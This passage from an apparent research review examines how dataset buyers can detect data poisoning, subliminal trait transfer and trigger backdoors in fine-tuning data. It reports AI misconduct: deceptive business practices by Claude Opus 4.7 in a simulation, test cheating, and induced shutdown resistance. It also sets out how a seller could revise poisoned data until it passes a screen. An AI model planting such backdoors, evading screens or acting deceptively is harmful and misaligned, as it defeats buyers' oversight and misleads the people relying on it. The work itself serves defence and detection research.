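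The experiments used one model, small adapters and simple preferences that the teacher had in every task. Traits that appear only under a trigger remain untested.

### Searching for the instruction behind the data

Hu and colleagues start from the fact that many teachers in these experiments got their trait from a written instruction, such as "You love cats." Suppose the original model wrote the data under an instruction $s^*$. The average loss of the same model under another instruction $s$ is

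$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $p$ gives the probability of each response. The first term is the randomness of the teacher's own responses, which doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how far the model's predictions under $s$ differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when $s=s^*$. So no instruction can fit the data better than the one that produced them, at least with unlimited, unfiltered data.

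SALVE searches for an instruction that fits the dataset well. It trains a "soft prompt", 128 lists of numbers that take the place of words in the system prompt, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put the soft prompt into words. A search builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict a sample of 256 rows. A run took about 1.5 hours on one A100 chip, which is no faster than some trial fine-tuning runs, but SALVE produces a description of the trait instead of a model to question.

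SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven standard prompt-search methods each failed in all 20 of their runs. An earlier method that also has the model verbalise a soft prompt succeeded 17 times, so verbalisation seems to matter more than the details of the search. With SALVE's prompts as instructions, the model chose the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 5% under its default prompt.

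SALVE recovered preferences even when students had not acquired them. Some of those students, Llama models, did acquire the preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to their system prompt during both training and testing. Finding no trait in a trial run therefore doesn't mean the data can't transmit one.

SALVE worked less well when the teacher's preference came from changes to its activations instead of from instructions, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the candidate prompts included one that named the animal, but the search chose a different one, probably because a more general description fitted the data better. Diluting the data also hid the trait. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it, so on mixed data it was no more sensitive than a trial fine-tuning run.

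### Genuine rows in an engineered selection

SALVE can also detect a trait that was planted only by selecting rows, without writing or altering any. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich et al., 2026) showed that selecting rows from an ordinary preference dataset is enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. Most rows have nothing to do with, say, replying in Spanish, but each is slightly more or less compatible with that behaviour. These small effects largely cancel in an ordinary dataset, but they add up if someone selects many of the more compatible rows.

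Models trained on engineered selections from a data pool acquired preferences, adopted a persona or replied in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. The appropriate null model is a random selection from the same pool, but a tester who doesn't know what behaviour to look for won't know which feature to compare.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that these selections, unlike number sequences, affect models with different architectures. The buyer's trial model therefore doesn't have to match the final one as closely. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data amplify tendencies a model already has. If so, a trial model without the tendency might still not show the effect.

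Hu and colleagues used this approach to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs that encouraged sycophancy, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach, and a second call to the same model checked whether any guess was right. Repeating this ten times per prompt gave these success rates:

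| Model used for the search | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Rnj-1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Every model produced at least one informative prompt, but five of the 15 runs failed, so a buyer should run the search several times. One failed run produced a prompt for mean responses, which are almost the opposite of sycophancy. Results for a second selection, which encouraged malicious behaviour, were similarly good but uneven.

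The control was 25,000 pairs chosen at random from the same pool. SALVE almost always returned generic prompts for it, with success rates near zero. This is better evidence than most methods for detecting hidden traits can offer, but it shows only that SALVE rarely recovered the two traits the researchers were looking for from random data. A buyer with no particular trait in mind might react to any alarming prompt, and the control doesn't measure how often SALVE would return one for honest data. Recovered prompts can also contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about sycophancy.

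### Comparing a trial model with its base

The *PoisonForge* attacks described earlier make a model mention something, such as a country, whenever it does one kind of task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such attacks by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. The method is meant for finished models, but a buyer could use it on a trial model.

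The method starts with prompts for 141 candidate tasks and measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-token predictions on each. For the three tasks with the largest changes, it then samples responses from the base and fine-tuned models. It raises an alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

The researchers fine-tuned 108 Llama models, each on 1,000 ordinary rows and 10 to 50 planted ones. The method identified the right task in 56 of them. In 53 of the models, the attack put the planted content in at least 60% of responses to the target task, and the method caught 45 of these. It also identified the right task in 61 of 108 Qwen models. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to say "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

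If 1% of datasets are engineered in this way, and a method catches 52% of them but also flags one clean model in 30, only one in seven of its flags will be correct. Skipping the first stage makes the multiple-testing problem much worse. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

The shortlist is also the method's weak point. Ordinary training changes a model's predictions too, so the shortlist can miss the target task when there are many legitimate ones. In a test on 12 models, increasing the number of ordinary tasks from 20 to 40 or 100 cut correct identifications from 8 to at most 2. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to 8, but required over three times as much computation in the second stage. With the target task removed from the candidates, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean.

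A smaller trial model can be informative for this kind of attack. With the same 12 sets of attack settings, the method identified the right task in 8 of 12 Qwen models at each of three sizes (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters). It identified the task in 8 of 12 Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but only 4 of 12 with 3 billion. Most of the smaller Llama models had learned the planted behaviour, since the second stage detected it in 10 of them when given the task, but the first stage often left that task off the shortlist.

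### Why the trial needs the final mixture

A trial on the purchased dataset alone can miss a backdoor that appears only after the buyer mixes in other data, as the one with archaic bird names did. Clarke and colleagues found an even stronger effect with number sequences from a teacher model told to answer in German. All 5,000 planted rows had the name Michael in the prompt. After training on these rows alone, Qwen3-8B never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number sequences from the same model without the German instruction, Qwen3-8B replied in German to 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

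Training on the planted rows alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 rows, the effect was strongest when 30% were planted and disappeared when all were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If there are $n_p$ planted and $n_c$ clean rows, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

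$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

$q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ describes how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and $c$ describes how hard it is to link the trait to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 planted rows alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean rows raises the share to 76%, while adding unrelated clean rows leaves it at 3%.

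The experiments mostly suggest that clean data brings out a trait more when it resembles the planted rows. Replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions reduced the German replies to zero. But general instructions were similar enough in another experiment, where the planted rows showed a model cheating on simple tasks under a standing instruction that asked it only to pass the grading script. After training on these rows alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to broader questions under that instruction were harmful or otherwise misaligned. This rose to 15.7% when closely matched clean data was added, and to 9.7% when the general instructions in Alpaca were added instead.

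Trial fine-tuning on a small random sample of the final mixture can miss a planted trait. Even with 100,000 clean rows, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted rows to learn the German backdoor. If the mixture contained 1,000 planted rows, a random tenth would contain only about 100, probably too few for the trial to reveal the backdoor. A buyer who needs to save computing time should therefore try a smaller model before cutting the data.

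### What could pass a trial

An adaptive adversary needs a trait that doesn't appear under the conditions of the trial, such as one that appears only in the full-size model. Data that work on only one base model, as the number sequences mostly do, can produce such a trait, but the buyer can counter this by training an adapter on that same model. Adapters can still give different results from full fine-tuning. In the German experiment with a Gemma model, adapters of every tested size learned the backdoor, while most fully fine-tuned models learned it and then lost it as training continued.

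If the trait appears only when a model is trained on the final mixture, the adversary has to predict what data the buyer will add, and that data has to resemble the planted rows. The buyer can keep the other data private and run the trial on the full mixture. The buyer can also remove features that distinguish one source from another, since a backdoor that uses such a feature as its trigger fails without it.

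Making the trait depend on a trigger is probably the easiest way to pass the test, but the trigger has to appear in the planted rows, where the buyer may find it. The buyer can repeat the questions with names, standing instructions and formats taken from the training data, especially those that the word tests flag. The match doesn't always have to be exact. In the cheating experiment, an instruction that only resembled the original produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model.

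Hiding planted content from the comparison with a base model also usually makes an attack less effective. Sun and colleagues tested 12 attacks that varied their wording so that no single phrase would recur. All 12 were less effective than the originals, and the method caught the two that still reached the 60% mark. However, another attack that varied its wording stayed above 60% and escaped detection, so hiding the content doesn't always weaken an attack enough to stop it.

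## People and language models reading a dataset for side effects

A buyer learns from a trial model only what they think to ask it, and reading the data is an obvious way to find good questions. A careful reader might also notice a problem that no statistic measures. Ye and colleagues tested how well people and language models do this, using their collection of 6,575 small instruction datasets with unexpected side effects.

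Each dataset has about 150 rows and targets one of eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as though from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. One dataset contains friendly advice on taco seasoning, baked sausages and how to explain carrying the one when adding. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home".

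### Three measurements

Elicitation tests whether the side effect is real. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on each dataset and asked the resulting model 75 to 96 questions, most of which did not mention the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. A dataset qualified if the fine-tuned model's average score was above the original model's 95% confidence interval and at least three answers scored above zero.

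This standard is easy to meet. One self-harm dataset met it with 5 of 80 answers above zero, and ordinary instruction data can also meet it for some behaviours. For an expanded version of the collection, the researchers therefore also required a dataset's score to be more than three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on random rows from the Tulu 3 data. When they retrained on 540 of the datasets that had passed this test, only 66% passed again. So a reader may fail to predict a side effect because the effect is weak or unstable.

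Naturalness measures how much a dataset looks like real training data. GPT-5.6 Terra picked the more realistic dataset in each pair. Single comparisons were unreliable, since its choice reversed in 42% of clear-cut cases when the order of the pair was swapped. Ratings based on 16 comparisons were much more consistent, and many of the datasets scored as high as real Tulu 3 data.

Surprisingness measures how badly readers predict the effect. In the multiple-choice version, three GPT-5.6 models each read the whole dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours. All three were wrong on 20% of the collection. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 read the dataset and made up to four guesses without seeing a list of behaviours.

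### The reading test

Ye and colleagues then gave 64 of the datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers. Each researcher read eight of them, plus an extra dataset whose rows openly showed a behaviour. The results exclude the four people who misidentified its behaviour. The others first saw ten rows of each dataset and could open the rest, which they did in 35% of trials. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset before choosing one of the eight behaviours.

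Many of the datasets turned out to induce several behaviours, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it named any of them. They also reported results for the intended behaviour alone:

| Answer counted as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset induced | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| The intended behaviour only | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

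The first row overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol reads datasets. At least 43 of the 64 datasets made the trained model resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading anything would score at least 67% and beat the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the intended behaviour, it usually gave this answer, and 44 of those 64 answers (69%) were correct, about the same rate as giving it for datasets picked at random. The second row is a better measure of reading skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol is still far ahead of people on it.

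The researchers probably did better than chance, but not by much. They scored 13 percentage points above chance on the first measure and 8 on the second, with confidence intervals of about 7 points either way. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

### How the datasets were chosen

Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets by how many of the three GPT-5.6 models had identified the intended behaviour. For each behaviour, they picked two datasets that no model had identified, two that one had, two that two had, and two that all three had. This fixes the three models' average accuracy on the intended behaviour at 50%, whatever it is in the full collection. Their individual scores were 44%, 45% and 61%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, and the 57% in the table comes from running it again with more reasoning, so that figure is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on other datasets.

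The choice also affected the human scores, because people and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. People scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three models had identified, and 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two figures.) People also did worse on the most natural-looking datasets.

A more serious problem for a buyer is that every dataset in the test had a side effect, and the models were told so. A buyer first needs to know whether anything is wrong with a dataset, but the models had no way to answer that nothing was, so the test can't measure a false positive rate. Ye and colleagues offered "none of the above" as an option in an early experiment, but removed it because the models chose it too often.

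### Guessing without a list

The open-ended results are closer to a buyer's situation. This is how well the best of Claude Opus 4.8's guesses matched the intended behaviour across the whole collection:

| Best match among up to four guesses | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Full | 19.1% |
| Partial | 36.9% |
| Weak or ambiguous | 24.8% |
| None | 19.2% |

Even when one guess is a full match, the buyer may also have as many as three wrong guesses and no way to tell which is right. The scoring was also generous, because the judge could see the trained model's answers and credit a guess that described them in different words. In the expanded collection, a guess matched a behaviour 19% of the time when the dataset induced that behaviour and 7% of the time when it did not. So a guess is some evidence of a side effect, but far too weak to justify rejecting a dataset.

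Guesses are more useful as hypotheses to test on a trial model, which can confirm or refute four of them with little compute. Better readers may also be possible, but a larger general-purpose model would not necessarily be more accurate, since the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models was not consistently the most accurate. Ye and colleagues hope that their collection will help researchers train models for this task, and cite *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) as an early attempt. The collection could also provide a harder test for methods that predict behaviour from activations.

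These datasets are tiny, however. A model can read 150 rows at once, but the Olmo 3 dataset discussed earlier has about 15,000 times as many. A reader would have to work from samples or summaries and could miss a pattern visible only across the whole set.

### A side effect that nobody planted

The business-skills data mentioned earlier contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, refers to training "that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" rather than to a dataset. Anthropic discovered the problem because it monitors how different training environments affect its models, so the evidence came from the effects of the training and not from a reader who predicted them.

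Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. The new model no longer showed the same misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It also made less money:

| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests another reason for the very low balance at maximum effort. The model wrote about five times as much reasoning at that setting, so it had to condense its memory of earlier events more than twice as often. According to the post, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had also used deceptive business practices in the simulation, so the behaviour was not unique to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and Opus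 4.8 also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the dishonesty came from the removed training.

The training in this case had a legitimate purpose and apparently taught the skills it was meant to teach. Someone reading the data for signs of bad intentions would have had no reason to reject it.

### Agents that read the data and question the model

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning With Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) combined reading the dataset with testing the fine-tuned model. Their method is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own data. A malicious customer can use this service to remove the model's safeguards, so the company needs to check the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.

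Their auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. It could view individual rows, have another model summarise the whole dataset, run code, query the model being fine-tuned before and after training, and measure how often that model complied with 330 harmful requests. It could also rewrite those requests in a format it had found in the data. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

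The agent faced eight attacks. Two made the model comply when it received a particular standing instruction, and two taught it to answer in a code. One hid 10 harmful rows among 990 ordinary ones. Two used insecure computer code, one of them with a trigger, and the last used number sequences from a misaligned teacher model. Five harmless datasets, including Alpaca and a set of Kashmiri texts, served as controls.

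Filtering the rows one by one failed to detect these attacks. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset with 10 harmful rows, it flagged only harmless rows.

Testing the model without reading the data was not much better, because many of the attacked models behaved normally until prompted in the right format. In one of the coded attacks, the agent looked at three rows, worked out the code, and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same code, which confirmed what the agent had suspected from the data.

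### What the data alone revealed

Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, which makes 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the true positive rate at three false positive rates:

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing rows only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questioning the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
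| Rows and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Rows, questions and reformatted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The paper's conclusion gives the best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate as 50%, rounded down. Before any fine-tuning, when only the rows are available, the detection rate is 23%. The agent had a higher AUC when it only viewed rows than when it used every tool, so it ranked datasets fairly well from the data alone. But it could not confirm its strongest suspicions, so some harmless datasets scored as high as the attacks.

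It also viewed only one row at a time, and its audits lasted about 20 steps. Even if it used every step to view a random row, it would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 10 harmful rows among 1,000. It was able to detect this attack because the summary tool covers every row. That tool needs no fine-tuned model, but Egler and colleagues did not test it and row viewing together without other tools, so a thorough reading of the data might do better than 23%.

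The 1% false positive rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single audit out of 100. Raising the threshold enough to exclude that audit cuts the true positive rate from 56% to 6%. The 100 audits also cover only five harmless datasets, and adding a sixth that the agent always flagged would have raised the false positive rate to 17.5%. Even if the 56% and 1% rates were accurate, only about 36% of flags would be correct when 1% of datasets are engineered.

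Some of the false alarms had a real basis. For example, training on Alpaca can weaken a model's safeguards, although nobody designed the dataset to do that. In other cases the agent was wrong. It gave a high risk score to a dataset on proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

The agent can also be right for the wrong reasons. It was least successful with the number sequences. When it did flag them, it had often mistaken the request to "give only the numbers" for an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, and then used similar wording to get harmful answers.

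When the agent could view rows and query the models, a single audit caught 6% of attacks with no false positives, while a second-stage agent that reviewed ten such audits and investigated further caught 49%. An audit cost about $1 and fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so ten audits are affordable. A buyer could use the same procedure on a trial model. However, all eight attacks made the model give harmful answers, so the results don't show whether an agent would notice a subtle preference for one company's products.

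### Sellers who can query the screen

A seller who can consult these readers before handing over the data can keep revising it until a version passes, as he could with a published statistical test. He may not even need to revise it, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same dataset. If each audit independently has a 56% chance of catching an attack, the seller has an 82% chance ($1-0.56^3$) of passing at least one of three audits. The buyer can prevent this by storing the first verdict, or by averaging several audits before reporting a verdict.

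Averaging doesn't help against a seller who changes the data in response to each verdict. Suppose a reader's score for how harmless a dataset looks is $s=q+e$, where $q$ is how harmless it would look to readers in general and $e$ is this reader's error. A seller who keeps the highest-scoring of many versions is selecting for a large $e$ as well as a large $q$. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that remains when an independent reader scores it is

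$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are their standard deviations. Ye and colleagues estimated this ratio for repeated multiple-choice answers from one model. It was 0.67 for a single answer and 0.94 for the average of eight. Averaging therefore removes most of the random error, but it leaves the blind spots that the model has every time. With unlimited queries, a seller can find those.

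*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), a stress test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that training data optimised against a screen could eventually pass it and still make a small model misaligned.

How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on how strong the screen is. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, offer a loose comparison. In coding tasks with safeguards on, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.1% of the time when the model reasoned before acting. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 37.5% of the scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.1% chance of success, that figure would have been 98.5%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. The attacker never succeeded against Mythos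 Preview under the same conditions.

### Private judges and limited feedback

A held-out judge is a reader that the seller cannot query. Ye and colleagues, for example, kept some models out of their search and used them only for the final scoring. Part of the search kept only datasets that its own judges rated at least 0.95 out of 1 for harmlessness. Yet the held-out models identified the intended behaviour in these datasets more often than in datasets from another method that did not use such judges. The methods differ in other ways, but this suggests that fooling one reader gives limited protection against detection by another.

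A held-out judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first judge. When two of the models in the study graded answers for the target behaviours, their scores for the datasets correlated at 0.96. Such close agreement is reassuring for a measurement, but it would mean that a second judge added little to a screen. The held-out judge also has to be hard to copy. If it is a commercial model with a predictable prompt, the seller can run the same model as often as he likes. Private reference data and private test questions are harder to reproduce.

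The buyer can also limit what the seller learns from each submission. Suppose any given engineered dataset has at most a probability $\beta$ of passing, because the seller doesn't know the private parts of the screen. The buyer accepts $k$ submissions and answers only "pass" or "fail". Until the seller passes, every answer is "fail", so he could have written all $k$ versions in advance. The probability that at least one passes is therefore at most

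$$k\beta.$$

With $\beta$ at 1% and three submissions, this limit is 3%. If the buyer instead reports a score with ten possible failing values, the seller can write a different second version for each score and a different third version for each pair of scores, for a total of $1+10+100=111$ possible versions. The same calculation then gives a limit of 111%, which guarantees nothing.

Limited feedback can keep a screen effective only if the screen is already strong. An agent that misses 44% of attacks will probably pass one within three submissions, even if it doesn't explain its decisions. A seller can also get around the limit by submitting under several names. Limited feedback also makes it harder for honest sellers to correct their datasets, because a bare "fail" doesn't tell them what to fix.

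An adversary who adapts a dataset until no reader flags it may have to accept a less reliable effect. In Ye and colleagues' collection, 84% of the datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models identified also produced the behaviour in five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three missed. Evidence that readers miss can still appear in the trained model. Among datasets that reproduced their intended behaviour on retraining, 96% also induced at least one of 17 other behaviours, and the average was four. A buyer who trains a trial model may therefore notice that something is wrong without testing for the behaviour the seller intended, provided the buyer knows how much training on ordinary data changes the model's answers to the same questions.
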